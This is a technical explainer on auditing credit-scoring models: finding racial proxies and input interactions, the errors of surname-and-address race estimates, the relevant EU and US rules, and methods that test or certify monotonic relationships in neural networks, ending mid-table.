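Checking every expression is impractical even for a linear model with many inputs, because a score that adds up 90 terms contains about 10²⁷ different partial sums. *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models* (Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson, 2018) presents a way to search them without listing them.

The method considers every component of the model. A component can include any fraction of each term. If a score is 0.5 × income − 0.4 × accounts, then 0.5 × income − 0.2 × accounts is a component that includes all of the first term and half of the second. A component's association is its squared correlation with the protected attribute, and its influence is its variance divided by the variance of the whole score.

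Both quantities can be represented geometrically. Each term is an arrow whose length is its standard deviation, and the cosine of the angle between two arrows is their correlation. Components associated strongly enough with race lie in a cone around the arrow for race or in the opposite cone. The goal of the search is to find the longest component inside these cones. Finding it exactly can be difficult, so Yeom and colleagues also give an approximate search that can overestimate a component's length but never underestimate it. If this search finds nothing, the model has no proxy above the thresholds, but anything it finds could be a false alarm that the auditor must check. The searches took less than a second.

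The clearest result came from a model that predicted violent crime rates in 1,994 US communities from 90 inputs. Race here meant the difference between the percentages of Black and white residents. Yeom and colleagues found these associations with it:

| Quantity | Association with race |
|---|---|
| Actual crime rate | 0.48 |
| Model's prediction | 0.65 |
| Most strongly associated single input | 0.73 |
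| A component that uses 58 inputs | 0.85 |

The component's influence was 0.34, so it was not a minor part of the model. This is direct evidence that many inputs together can form a stronger proxy than any one of them alone. However, the inputs described whole communities, and community averages are often more closely related to one another than facts about individuals are.

By contrast, Yeom and colleagues found only weak proxies for race when they studied a Chicago police model that scored people for their risk of involvement in a shooting. They could not obtain the model itself, so they fitted a linear model to its scores and examined that instead. Gang membership accounted for much of what they found. Their method can exempt one input whose use is justified. It then flags a component only if the component would still be a proxy without that input, or if it is substantially more associated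 with race than the exempt input is. The second condition prevents a lender from exempting income and then combining it with other inputs to identify race more accurately.

A component's influence can greatly exaggerate its effect on the final score. In the crime model, one component had 14.5 times the variance of the whole prediction, because other terms cancelled most of it. In an extreme case, a model might give one column a weight of 10 and an identical column a weight of −9. The first term would have an influence of 100, although their combined weight would be only 1.

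### Applying the search to a deep network

Datta and colleagues note that their language could express a deep network, but that the program would be too large to search, and they left deep learning to future work. A layer of 100 units alone has about 10³⁰ subsets to check, and a proxy may be a weighted combination that no single expression contains. Their implementation also misses large numbers of separate expressions that each have little influence but matter together.

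An auditor could apply the linear version to a network's last hidden layer, whose units enter the score as a weighted sum. The auditor would treat those units as the inputs of a linear model and could search that model's components in seconds. This search would still miss a nonlinear use of race in an earlier layer that leaves no linear trace in the last one.

The component search would also be stricter than erasure. Erasure tests whether the score uses the difference between the groups, while the component search also finds differences that other parts of the score offset. In the earlier network whose score was h₁ + h₂, debts were higher in group A and late payments were higher in group B, so the differences cancelled and erasing race did not change the score. But if the units are independent within each group with variance 1, and the groups are equal in size, the component h₁ has an association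 of 0.2 with race and an influence of 0.63. Yeom and colleagues advise against thresholds much higher than 0.05, so their method would flag debts as a proxy. Whether that is a false alarm depends on whether the lender may use debts despite their link to race.

### Detecting interactions

Interaction detectors identify which inputs a model combines, and they work on deep networks. The basic calculation compares an applicant with a reference applicant, whose values are r₁ and r₂:

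f(x₁, x₂) − f(x₁, r₂) − f(r₁, x₂) + f(r₁, r₂)

The result is zero if the model f only adds up separate effects. For XOR, with both of the applicant's inputs at 1 and both reference values at 0, the result is 0 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −2.

When there are more than two inputs, the result for a pair may also depend on the values of the others. The Shapley interaction index takes a weighted average over every way of setting some of the other inputs to the applicant's values and the rest to the reference values. With 100 inputs, there are about 3 × 10²⁹ such settings for each pair, so for a general network a program can only sample them.

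Integrated Hessians instead uses the second derivative of the score with respect to two inputs, which measures how the effect of one input changes with the other. It adds up these derivatives along a path from the reference to the applicant. This requires far fewer calculations, but it does not work directly on networks built from ReLU units. Their outputs are piecewise linear, so the second derivative is zero almost everywhere. Analysts can replace each ReLU with a smooth curve, although they are then explaining a slightly different network.

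Methods of measuring interactions between inputs can give different results for the same model. Suppose a model multiplies two inputs, the applicant's values are 3 and 5, and the reference values are 0. The Shapley interaction index assigns the whole output of 15 to the interaction, while Integrated Hessians assigns 7.5 to the interaction and the other 7.5 to the inputs' own effects.

The choice of reference can reverse the sign of an interaction. The small network from the beginning scored applicants by income and number of accounts. For the applicant with an income of $30,000 and five accounts, the interaction between these inputs is +8 when the reference is someone with no income and no accounts, and −5 when the reference is the applicant with $60,000 and two accounts.

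Checking pairs of inputs can also miss larger combinations. Suppose a model outputs 1 if an odd number of three inputs are 1. For an applicant whose inputs are all 1 and a reference whose inputs are all 0, any two inputs have an interaction of −2 when the third is 0 and +2 when it is 1. The Shapley interaction index averages these to zero for every pair, even though the output depends entirely on the combination of all three inputs.

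These methods do not test for a link to race, which is their most important limitation for the lender. A detector will find no interactions in a model that only adds up a hundred weak clues to race, and the interactions it finds in other models may be unrelated to race. It is more useful for making a shortlist of the pairs of inputs that interact most strongly in the lender's model. The lender could then check the racial mix among applicants with each combination of values. It should not rely on explanations alone, since people can make them misleading.

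### Estimating missing group labels

Nearly all these audits require each applicant's race. When US lenders and regulators lack it, they commonly use Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), the combination of surname and address mentioned earlier. For a person with surname s in area g, the probability of belonging to group r is

P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) P(g | r) / Σ P(r′ | s) P(g | r′)

The sum runs over all groups r′. Suppose that half the people with a certain surname are Black and half are white, and that an area contains 0.02% of all Black people and 0.005% of all white people. The probability that someone with that surname who lives there is Black is 0.02/(0.02 + 0.005), or 80%. A later version adds first names. The assumption of independence within each group fails if, for example, relatives with the same surname live near one another.

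The CFPB used such estimates in a series of car-loan cases that began with Ally Bank in 2013, and critics questioned whether the estimates were reliable enough to justify the consequences. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, examined the errors in such estimates using records of 1.85 million North Carolina voters who had reported their race. They labelled each voter with the most probable race given the voter's names and address. Of the people they labelled Black, 74% had reported being Black. But the method labelled only 65% of all Black voters as Black, and it labelled 32% of them white.

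They then matched each voter with the average car-insurance premium for someone of the same age and sex in the same ZIP code, with an identical car and driving record. The table gives the difference from white voters in dollars per month:

| Group | Self-reported race | Expected from mislabelling alone | Estimated race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 2.66 | 1.71 | 3.42 |
| Hispanic | 3.55 | 2.52 | 3.32 |
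| Asian | 2.04 | 1.68 | 1.77 |

Mislabelling alone shrinks the gaps because it mixes the groups. About 22% of the people labelled Black were white, which lowers that group's expected gap to $2.08. The Black, Hispanic and other voters labelled white raise the white average by $0.37, so the expected gap between the two labelled groups is $1.71.

The measured gap for Black voters was twice that, and larger than the true gap. The errors were not random, because both the labels and the premiums depended on address. White voters labelled Black probably tend to live in areas with many Black residents, where premiums may also be higher. When Xin and colleagues controlled for age, sex and the ZIP code's income, poverty and unemployment, the estimated labels still gave a gap of $2.27, compared with $1.74 for self-reported race. An auditor therefore cannot assume that label errors make a lender look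 either better or worse than it is.

Another source of error is turning probabilities into single labels. Someone who is Black with a probability of 55% becomes simply Black. Kurbucz (2026), in *Coarsening Latent-Class Probabilities*, compared the two approaches for 464,700 registered voters in one North Carolina county, using only surnames to estimate race. The outcome was the number of November elections in which each person had voted. The gaps below compare each group with white voters in the same precinct, in standard deviations:

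| Group | Self-reported race | Probabilities | Single labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | −0.076 | −0.011 | −0.040 |
| Hispanic | −0.551 | −0.520 | −0.454 |
| Asian | −0.525 | −0.524 | −0.428 |

Probabilities were much better for the two large gaps. For Black voters, both methods missed much of a small gap, and probabilities missed more. The better average performance is therefore little reassurance to a lender concerned about differences between Black and white borrowers.

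Single labels can also make a wrong answer look precise. In one of Kurbucz's simulations, they produced confidence intervals that were 39% narrower than the correct ones and contained the true value only 1% of the time. The theory behind using probabilities requires that the estimate not help predict the outcome once race and the factors already controlled for are known. Estimates based on surnames may come close to meeting this condition for voting, but estimates based on addresses probably would not meet it for loan repayment, since neighbourhoods also differ in wealth.

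Estimated group labels can also cause a search to miss proxies. Suppose the estimated probability of belonging to a group averages 0.60 for members and 0.06 for everyone else. If 60% of applicants in a region are members, the expected estimate of their share is 0.6 × 0.60 + 0.4 × 0.06, or about 38%. A search with a 60% threshold would miss this region, even though its true share meets the threshold. Sharma recommends lowering the threshold to the estimate expected for a true proxy, which requires measuring the two averages in a sample of people whose race is known.

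That correction fails for ZIP codes when the labels are estimated from addresses, because the audit then partly compares the address with itself. A classifier trained to predict estimated race from the lender's inputs would have the same problem, because it could succeed by learning the formula that produced the labels.

### Collecting sensitive data for an audit

Asking applicants which group they belong to, which the CFPB allows for self-testing, is more reliable than guessing, and the lender could check its estimates against even a sample of answers. Applicants who answer may differ from those who do not, so the lender would need to compare the other inputs of both sets of applicants.

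In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation generally prohibits processing data that reveal someone's racial or ethnic origin, religion, health or sexual orientation, with exceptions such as explicit consent. The prohibition does not cover sex or age, so a European lender can audit for them more easily. It would probably still apply to ethnicity estimated from surnames, since the Court of Justice held in 2022 that the prohibition can cover data that reveal such information indirectly.

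Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, makes an exception that lets providers of high-risk AI systems process sensitive data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. High-risk systems include most of those that assess people's creditworthiness. The provider must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must also restrict access to the sensitive data, not pass them to others, record why it needed them, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended.

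The exception lets a provider use such data but does not require anyone to supply them, so a lender with no records of ethnicity would still have to ask its customers. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the exception to other AI systems and to companies that use AI systems but do not provide them. It also proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems. The rules for a lender's audit therefore depend on which version of the Act is in force at the time.

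## What it means for a learned relationship to match a prior expectation

To check a model against prior expectations, analysts write down how each input should affect the predictions, then compare the trained model with their list. The check requires no data on race, so it appeals to lenders that would otherwise have to estimate applicants' race from their names and addresses. But an expectation such as "more debt means more risk" can refer to several properties, and a model may have some of them without the others.

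### Six kinds of expectation

In the table, f is a model's predicted risk of default, and an applicant's other inputs stay fixed.

| Expectation | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sign | Raising the input raises f on average | Late payments tend to raise risk |
| Monotonicity | Raising the input never lowers f for anyone | One more late payment never makes an applicant look safer |
| Relative importance | Raising one input raises f at least as much as raising another by the same amount | A payment over 60 days late counts at least as much as one 30 to 59 days late |
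| Shape | f follows a certain kind of curve, such as one where each increase adds less than the last | A fifth late payment adds less risk than a first |
| Irrelevance | Changing the input leaves f unchanged | The hour of the application makes no difference |
| No interaction | f is a sum of separate effects, g(x₁) + h(x₂) | A late payment adds the same risk however long the applicant has had her job |

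In the small network at the beginning, one more credit account lowered the four applicants' repayment scores by 0.5 on average but raised the score of the applicant earning $60,000. The average effect therefore had the expected sign, even though the network was not monotonic in the number of accounts.

The sign of a relationship also doesn't show its size. *How Simple Can It Get?* (2026) gives an example formula for credit-card default risk that multiplies together utilization (the share of a credit limit in use) raised to the power 1.4, months employed to the power −0.9, and age to the power −0.4. A simplified version keeps only the signs, so the powers become 1, −1 and −1. If one applicant has twice the utilization and twice the months employed of another applicant of the same age, the original formula gives her a score about 1.4 times as high, while the simplified one gives both the same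 score. An analyst who checked only signs could not tell the two formulas apart.

*How to Address Monotonicity for Model Risk Management?* (Chen and Ye, 2023) defines a weak and a strong form of relative importance for credit scoring and other uses. The weak form compares two inputs only where they have the same value. It suits recent and old credit inquiries, an example from *Monotonic Neural Additive Models* (2022). For someone with no inquiries, a recent one should raise the predicted risk more than an old one, but for someone who already has several recent inquiries, another may add little. The strong form applies at all values, and Chen and Ye think it should hold for payments over 60 days late compared with those 30 to 59 days late.

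Reasonable expectations can conflict. Chen and Ye illustrate this with an additive model (one without interactions) that perfectly fits every borrower in its training data, none of whom has one late payment of each kind.

| Payments over 60 days late | Payments 30–59 days late | True risk | Additive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 0 | 2 | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 0 | 40% | 40% |
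| 1 | 1 | 35% | 50% |

The model gives a borrower with one payment over 60 days late and one less late payment a higher risk than a borrower with two payments over 60 days late. The first borrower could therefore improve her score by letting the shorter delay run past 60 days. Chen and Ye prove that the problem is general. If additional very late payments eventually stop adding risk, the strong form requires that a less late payment add none at that point either. Without interactions, the effect of a less late payment cannot depend on the number of very late payments, so it must be zero for every borrower. The lender has to give up one of these expectations or let the inputs interact.

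### Where expectations come from

Theory usually describes causes, while a predictive model learns associations. Kennedy (2005), in *Oh No! I Got the Wrong Sign! What Should I Do?*, describes economists who were puzzled that tighter monetary policy seemed to increase inflation. This could happen if central banks tightened policy because they expected inflation to rise. Similarly, a larger loan might be harder to repay, but if a lender offers its largest loans to its safest customers, larger loans may default less often.

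Kahneman and Klein (2009), as summarised in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026), concluded that expert intuition is valid when the environment is regular enough to learn and the expert has had long practice with feedback. Loan officers only partly meet these conditions. They may wait years to find out whether a borrower repays, and they seldom learn whether the applicants they rejected would have repaid. *Risk, Data, Alignment* (2026), a study of digital lending in Kenya, reports that credit scoring there relied on expert guessing, and that one company was shocked by how its first model for new applicants performed.

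Makers of traditional credit scorecards routinely expect each input to affect the score in only one direction. *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* (2026) calls this a well-established best practice, not a regulatory requirement. The paper builds two scorecards from a public dataset of 150,000 borrowers, with the expectation that higher income means lower risk. Default rates mostly followed that pattern, falling to 4.38% in the highest income group, but they rose from 8.80% in the lowest group to 9.12% in the next. With about 14,000 people in each group, chance could easily produce this difference, so it is very weak evidence against the expectation.

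For the manual scorecard, the researchers redrew the boundaries between groups by hand and excluded any input they could not intuitively fit to its expected direction. A scorecard made this way will match its makers' expectations even if some of those expectations are wrong, so the match is not independent evidence for the model.

Some expectations express values rather than predictions. *Monotonicity for AI ethics and society* (2023) argues that recent missed payments should count more than old ones, even if the data suggest the opposite, because forgiveness is part of moral life. *Deontological Ethics By Monotonicity Shape Constraints* (Wang, 2020) proposes building principles such as "do not penalize good attributes" into models. Data cannot refute such expectations, and an accurate model that violates one may still be unacceptable.

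Common sense is the weakest guide. In Qu, Arguello and Wang's *Why is "Problems" Predictive of Positive Sentiment?* (2024), simple classifiers learned to separate positive from negative Amazon reviews. The word "problems" predicted a positive review. In reviews of car products, "fit" predicted a negative one, because customers tend to mention fit only when a part does not fit. The classifiers were also accurate on new reviews, so these patterns were not accidents of the training data.

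### A sign rule in US credit law

The law can also supply expectations. The age rule mentioned earlier, in the CFPB's *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications*, forbids a scoring system from assigning a "negative factor or value" to the age of an elderly applicant, which the CFPB defines as one aged 62 or older. A value is negative if it is less favourable than the lender's experience warrants or than the value for the most favoured class of younger applicants.

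Suppose a scorecard gives 10 points to applicants under 30, 20 to those aged 30 to 49, and 30 to those aged 50 to 61. Applicants aged 62 or over must get at least 30 points, even if the lender's experience would justify only 20. If experience justifies 35, they must get at least 35. The rule does not require monotonicity, since points may rise and fall with age among applicants under 62.

To count as statistically sound, a system must be based on data about creditworthy and non-creditworthy applicants, and the lender must validate it periodically. A loan officer who decides by judgment may not use age directly, but may consider related facts, such as how long an applicant has until retirement. A lender may use one scorecard for people in their twenties and another for everyone older without being treated as scoring age, but the age rule applies if the lender gives elderly applicants a scorecard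 covering a narrower age range.

The current text includes the April 2026 amendments, which removed the effects test but kept the age rule. The same section contains an irrelevance rule that bars a lender from considering whether an applicant has a telephone listing but allows it to consider whether there is a telephone in the applicant's home.

### Marginal and conditional relationships

Even a well-founded expectation can be about a different relationship than the one a model learns. Expectations are usually about marginal relationships, which compare people with different values of an input, regardless of how else they differ. A model with several inputs learns a conditional relationship, which compares people who differ in that input but have the same values for the others.

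Suppose the lender uses a linear model to predict how much of a loan a borrower will fail to repay. The inputs are the borrower's credit-card balances and total credit limit, and all three quantities are standardised, meaning rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Losses have a correlation of 0.6 with balances and 0.3 with limits. The two inputs have a correlation of 0.8, because people with high limits tend to borrow more. The standard formula, which Nickerson and Brown (2019) give in *Simpson's Paradox is suppression, but Lord's Paradox is neither*, produces these weights:

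balances: (0.6 − 0.3 × 0.8)/(1 − 0.8²) = 0.36/0.36 = 1.0

limit: (0.3 − 0.6 × 0.8)/(1 − 0.8²) = −0.18/0.36 = −0.5

The model's negative weight on the limit is consistent with the fact that borrowers with higher limits cause larger losses. A borrower whose limit is one standard deviation higher has balances that are 0.8 standard deviations higher on average. The higher balances add 0.8 to the predicted loss and the higher limit subtracts 0.5, which leaves the marginal effect of 0.3. The weight is negative because, among borrowers with the same balances, those with higher limits are using less of their available credit. An analyst who expected a positive weight because higher limits go with larger losses might therefore reject a correct model.

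The sign of the weight depends on how closely the inputs are related, even if their correlations with losses stay at 0.6 and 0.3:

| Correlation between inputs | Weight on balances | Weight on limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 0.3 | 0.56 | 0.13 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 1.00 | −0.50 |

The sign flips when the correlation between the inputs exceeds the ratio of their correlations with the outcome, here 0.3/0.6 = 0.5.

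The lender could get the expected sign by removing balances from the model. The weight on the limit would then be +0.3, but the model would explain 9% of the variation in losses, down from 45%. *Estimated Parameters Do Not Get the "Wrong Sign" Due To Collinearity* argues that leaving out correlated inputs is not a valid way to correct a surprising sign. It adds that a sign can also be wrong because the model already omits a relevant input.

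A surprising relationship often makes sense once we state exactly what stays fixed. In a study of auction prices for young racehorses, a horse's price rose with the prize money its mother had won but fell with the number of races she had won. As Kennedy explains, a mother who needed more wins to earn the same money must have won less valuable races. This reasoning is manageable with two inputs, but with several hundred, hardly anyone has a reliable expectation about what happens when one changes and all the others stay the same.

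### Inputs that help only in combination

An input can improve a model's predictions even if it has no marginal relationship with the outcome. Such an input is called a suppressor because it removes irrelevant variation from another input. In one of Nickerson and Brown's examples, the first input has a correlation of 0.44 with the outcome and 0.60 with the second input, which is uncorrelated with the outcome. The fitted weights are 0.69 and −0.41, and adding the second input raises the share of variation explained from 19% to 30%.

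In *cc-Shapley*, Martin and Haufe (2026) explain suppression with an imaginary blood test for diabetes. Diabetes adds 40 to a patient's glucose reading, and each unit of carbohydrate at breakfast adds 0.4. A reading of 125 is typical of both a healthy patient who ate 100 units and a diabetic patient who ate none. Given the same reading, a good model therefore predicts a lower risk of diabetes for the patient who ate more, but this does not mean that a large breakfast prevents diabetes.

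Local living costs could be a suppressor for the lender if they tend to raise salaries but are unrelated to default. A $60,000 salary buys less in an expensive city, so the model would predict a higher risk of default there for applicants with the same salary. An analyst who had listed living costs as irrelevant would see a violation, even though the model was using them correctly. The same mechanism can help a model infer race, as the earlier example of two correlated inputs showed.

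Martin and Haufe note that some definitions of suppressors contradict one another. They use a causal definition, based on variables with more than one cause, such as the glucose reading. They argue that an analyst generally cannot tell from the data alone whether a surprising effect is due to suppression or to a real influence on the outcome, and also needs to know something about how the data arose.

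### Three explanations for a surprise

A project in the mid-1990s tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that on one dataset a neural network reached an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. But a less accurate model made of readable rules had, surprisingly, learned that a history of asthma lowers the risk of death.

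According to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the project's doctors considered asthma a serious risk factor but thought the pattern in the data was probably real. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to admit might have sent patients with asthma home without the care that had kept them alive.

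The researchers chose logistic regression over the neural network. The regression model had learned the same asthma pattern, but they could correct it by changing one weight. They also knew ways to remove the asthma pattern from the network, but could not tell what other dangerous patterns the network had learned.

Caruana and colleagues later fitted a more accurate but still readable model to records of 14,199 pneumonia patients. It found the asthma pattern again, along with other surprises. Three of them have different explanations:

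| Surprise | Likely cause | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma lowers risk | Patients with asthma received more intensive care | The relationship is correct, but only under existing care |
| The model barely distinguishes heart rates between 40 and 120 | The data contain no rates in this range, apparently because hospitals recorded normal rates as 0 | The data are flawed |
| Among cancer patients, the youngest have the highest risk | Childhood cancers probably differ from adult ones | The expectation that risk always rises with age is wrong |

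The doctors' belief about asthma was a comparison between patients who receive the same care. The model had no input for care, so its comparison included the effects of the care patients actually got. Whether its prediction is acceptable depends on what the prediction is used for. In Caruana's *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (2022), the same model is suitable for a health insurer but needs repair before doctors use it to choose treatments.

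The lender could face a similar problem because its records cover only people it approved for loans. If loan officers approved applicants with late payments only when something else about them was reassuring, those borrowers might repay unusually often. A model trained on these records could learn that late payments indicate lower risk. This would be correct for borrowers the officers had approved, but dangerous if the model replaced the officers.

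Removing the surprising input before training is not always a good fix, because related inputs can take over part of its effect. Caruana recommends keeping such inputs during training and editing their effects afterwards. Averaging over racial groups, described earlier, takes the same approach.

The three diagnoses can be hard to tell apart. The pneumonia model also associated chest pain and chronic lung disease with lower risk. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients received earlier or more aggressive care, but wanted further investigation before changing the model. An explanation can be plausible without being true. Qu and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers highlighted random words in reviews as predictive, and participants invented reasons why they were. The lender's analysts should therefore write down their expectations before they see the model, and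 look for independent evidence for any later explanation.

Kennedy suggests treating a surprising sign as a statistical test. If the sign is clearly wrong, the analyst rejects the current version of the model and investigates. But so many faults can produce a wrong sign that it is hard to calculate how often the test would detect a faulty model. Kennedy also warns against adjusting a model until it gives the expected sign, because this may only fit the model to the peculiarities of one dataset.

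### What US bank supervisors ask for

Validating a model includes assessing what bank supervisors call its "conceptual soundness". Under the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2, 2026), this involves examining and documenting the model's design, construction and testing, including its assumptions, the judgments behind it and the choice of data. Three federal agencies replaced the supervisors' previous main guidance, a 2011 letter known as SR 11-7, with SR 26-2 on April 17, 2026.

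Under the guidance, evaluating a model's theory may be important in some cases, while "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be more practical in others. These alternatives are useful for a deep network, since economic theory does not determine what its weights should be. A bank could instead show how the predictions respond to each input. The passage does not require those responses to match anyone's expectations, but a reviewer would need some expectation to recognise a response as strange.

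Expert beliefs also need checking. When a model's design relies heavily on expert judgment, SR 26-2 recommends evaluating that judgment by comparing the model's predictions with real outcomes.

The guidance is not binding, and supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for ignoring it, but they can still act against violations of law or unsafe practices that result from poor model management. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It covers AI models other than generative and agentic AI, so it would apply to a network that scores loan applications at a large bank but not to a language model that reads applicants' emails.

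The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the agency that supervises national banks, also withdrew 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models. It announced that the agencies planned to request information about banks' use of AI, including the generative and agentic systems that the new guidance leaves out.

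## Methods that test or enforce expected relationships

Analysts can test a finished model against their expectations or constrain a model to meet them during training. Most available tools deal with monotonicity.

### Testing a finished model

Suppose the lender's model gives each applicant a risk score of

f = 3·ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + 2x₂

where x₁ measures debts and x₂ measures late payments, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The analysts expect the score to rise with late payments. When x₁ is below x₂, the first term is zero and the slope in x₂ is 2. When x₁ is above x₂, the slope is 2 − 3 = −1. If both inputs are spread evenly and independently, each case covers half of all applicants, and the average slope is +0.5. The average has the expected sign, yet a slightly worse payment record would lower the risk score of half the applicants.

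A partial dependence plot shows the model's average score at each value of an input. Here the average starts at 1.5, dips to 1.33 when x₂ is one third, and rises to 2. A separate curve for each applicant can reveal a larger dip, which an analyst is less likely to dismiss as noise. For someone with debts of 0.8, the score falls from 2.4 with no late payments to 1.6, then recovers only to 2. Koklev (2025), in *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, drew both kinds of plot for credit models and found local dips that contradicted the expected direction.

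Individual curves can also mislead, because each one changes a single input. In this example, the percentages are predicted risks of default:

| | No late payments | Late payments |
|---|---|---|
| Low debts | 35% | 20% |
| High debts | 20% | 30% |

For an applicant with high debts and late payments, both curves look right, since removing either problem lowers the risk from 30% to 20%. But removing both raises it to 35%. *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2020) reports a real case of this in a network that predicted reoffending from criminal records in Florida. Four of its 13 inputs counted earlier offences of various kinds, and higher counts should never have lowered the predicted risk. For one defendant, the curves for all four inputs rose as expected, but lowering several of the counts together increased the predicted risk. The network was trained with a penalty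 on such violations, but the penalty did not remove them all.

They found the case by running the test as a search. For one person, the program holds the other inputs fixed and searches for equal or lower values of the four inputs that give a higher risk. Any such values are a counterexample, which anyone can confirm by running the model twice.

Finding no counterexample proves much less if the search relies on random trials. If violations occupy a millionth of the possible inputs, 1,000 random trials will miss them 99.9% of the time. Testing the model only on past borrowers can also miss violations, since they often occur where the data are sparse.

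### Certifying that no violation exists

To rule out violations completely, Liu and colleagues turned the question into a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. The method works because each ReLU unit is either on or off. In the lender's formula, let z be 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off. The slope in x₂ is then 2 − 3z, and two constraints connect z to the inputs:

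x₁ − x₂ ≤ z and x₁ − x₂ ≥ −(1 − z)

The second constraint requires x₁ to be at least x₂ when z is 1, and the first requires x₁ to be at most x₂ when z is 0. A solver looks for the lowest slope that the constraints allow. Here it would return −1 and an applicant with that slope, such as one with debts of 0.8 and late payments of 0.2.

If the unit were ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − 2) instead, it would always output 0, because x₁ − x₂ is at most 1. The lowest slope would be 2, and the solver would prove that the model is monotonic for every applicant in the range, including those not yet seen.

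A simpler check multiplies the weights along each path from an input to the output and accepts the network if every product is positive. It would reject this second model, which is monotonic, because the path from x₂ through the unit has a product of −3. It would also have rejected a network that Liu and colleagues certified as monotonic, in which 42,972 of 100,000 paths had negative products.

The main limitation is network size. A layer of 100 units could have up to 2¹⁰⁰ on-off patterns, although a solver can discard large groups of them at once. Certification took less than four seconds with 100 units in the first layer, on a computer with 48 cores. Liu and colleagues consider an exact solution impractical with about 1,000 whole-number variables. A solver can stop early and return a lower bound on the slope, which is enough for certification if the bound is zero or more. A negative bound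 doesn't settle whether the slope is ever negative.

For deeper networks, the method certifies monotonicity two layers at a time, so it trains every pair of layers to be monotonic. This is stricter than necessary, because a network fails the check if one pair of layers reverses a quantity and the next reverses it back, even though the network is monotonic overall.

Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, also proves that checking monotonicity in a ReLU network is co-NP-complete, meaning it is as hard in the worst case as proving that a logical formula can never be true. The proof converts a formula into a network g that outputs zero everywhere if the formula can never be true, and reaches 1 for some input if it can. The network ReLU(g − t) then falls as t rises wherever g is above zero, so it is monotonic (non-decreasing) in t only if the formula can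 never be true. A general monotonicity checker could therefore determine whether any formula can be true. Wurm notes that this result was already known for ReLU networks, and that the problem is at least as hard for networks with the usual smooth S-shaped units. These results concern the worst case, and the lender's network might be much easier to check.

A certificate covers every combination of values in the chosen ranges, including impossible ones such as 20 late payments after one month of borrowing. So a network could fail certification solely because of applicants who cannot exist. The lender could exclude some of them by adding constraints to the program.

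Certification can also guide training. Liu and colleagues penalise slopes with the wrong sign at 1,024 random points in each training step, then try to certify the result. If that fails, they multiply the penalty's weight by ten and train again. *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* (2026) describes a related 2020 method by Sivaraman and colleagues that alternates training with verification and repairs the violations it finds.

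### Networks that are monotonic by design

A developer can avoid the check by building a model that cannot violate the expectation. The oldest way to do this with a neural network, from 1993, is to forbid negative weights. The value of every unit, including the output, then rises or stays level when an input rises. To make the output fall as an input such as income rises, the developer reverses that input's sign.

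*Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) explains why this is too restrictive. The usual activation functions, including ReLU, are convex, meaning they curve upward or are straight. Adding them with positive weights produces only convex functions, so each late payment would have to add at least as much to the score as the one before, even if a fifth actually matters less than the first.

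In 2023, Runje and Shankaranarayana solved this by using several types of unit in the same layer. For example, a unit that computes min(0, x − 3) provides the missing shape, rising until x reaches 3 and then staying level. Their networks can approximate any continuous monotonic function and can leave chosen inputs unconstrained. According to *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility*, Sartor and colleagues extended this work in 2025 to networks that use unbounded convex units.

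A lattice stores the model's output at the points of a regular grid and interpolates between them. With two yes-or-no inputs, the grid has four corners. The model is monotonic in late payments if the output at each corner with late payments is at least as high as at the neighbouring corner without them. *Global Optimization Networks* (2022) explains that many shape constraints become simple linear inequalities like these, which are easy to impose during training. It also lists other shapes that researchers have imposed, including diminishing returns. Even with two points per input, a grid for 20 inputs has more than a million corners, so practical systems combine many small lattices.

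*Monotonic Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (Krasnov, Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) adapts a type of network that learns a separate curve for each connection, and an analyst can plot these curves. Each curve depends on a series of coefficients that must increase. The design guarantees this by learning unrestricted numbers ω and making each coefficient exceed the previous one by e^ω, which is always positive, so ordinary training cannot produce a violation. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) builds networks from maximum and minimum operations and uses them to certify the safety of dynamical systems. It proves that these networks can approximate any monotonic function whose slopes are bounded.

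Krasnov and colleagues also prove that if a network sorts cases into separate clusters, a fully monotonic network can reproduce the same clusters with at most twice as many features. For instance, the feature x₁ − x₂ falls as x₂ rises, but a monotonic network can store x₁ and x₂ as two features without losing information. The theorem guarantees that such a network exists, but training may not find it.

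### Late payments of different lengths

Monotonicity in each input separately does not ensure that a payment 90 days late counts for more than one 30 days late. Chen and Ye's weak and strong forms of relative importance, introduced earlier, address this. If x counts the more serious event and y the less serious one, the strong form requires

f(x, y + c) ≤ f(x + c, y)

for all values of x and y and every positive c. The weak form requires it only where x = y.

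Chen and Ye tested a model that met the weak form on the same 150,000 borrowers used for the two scorecards described earlier. It added up a separate contribution for each length of delay, measured as an increase in the log-odds of default:

| Number of late payments | 30–59 days | 60–89 days | 90 days or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.8 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
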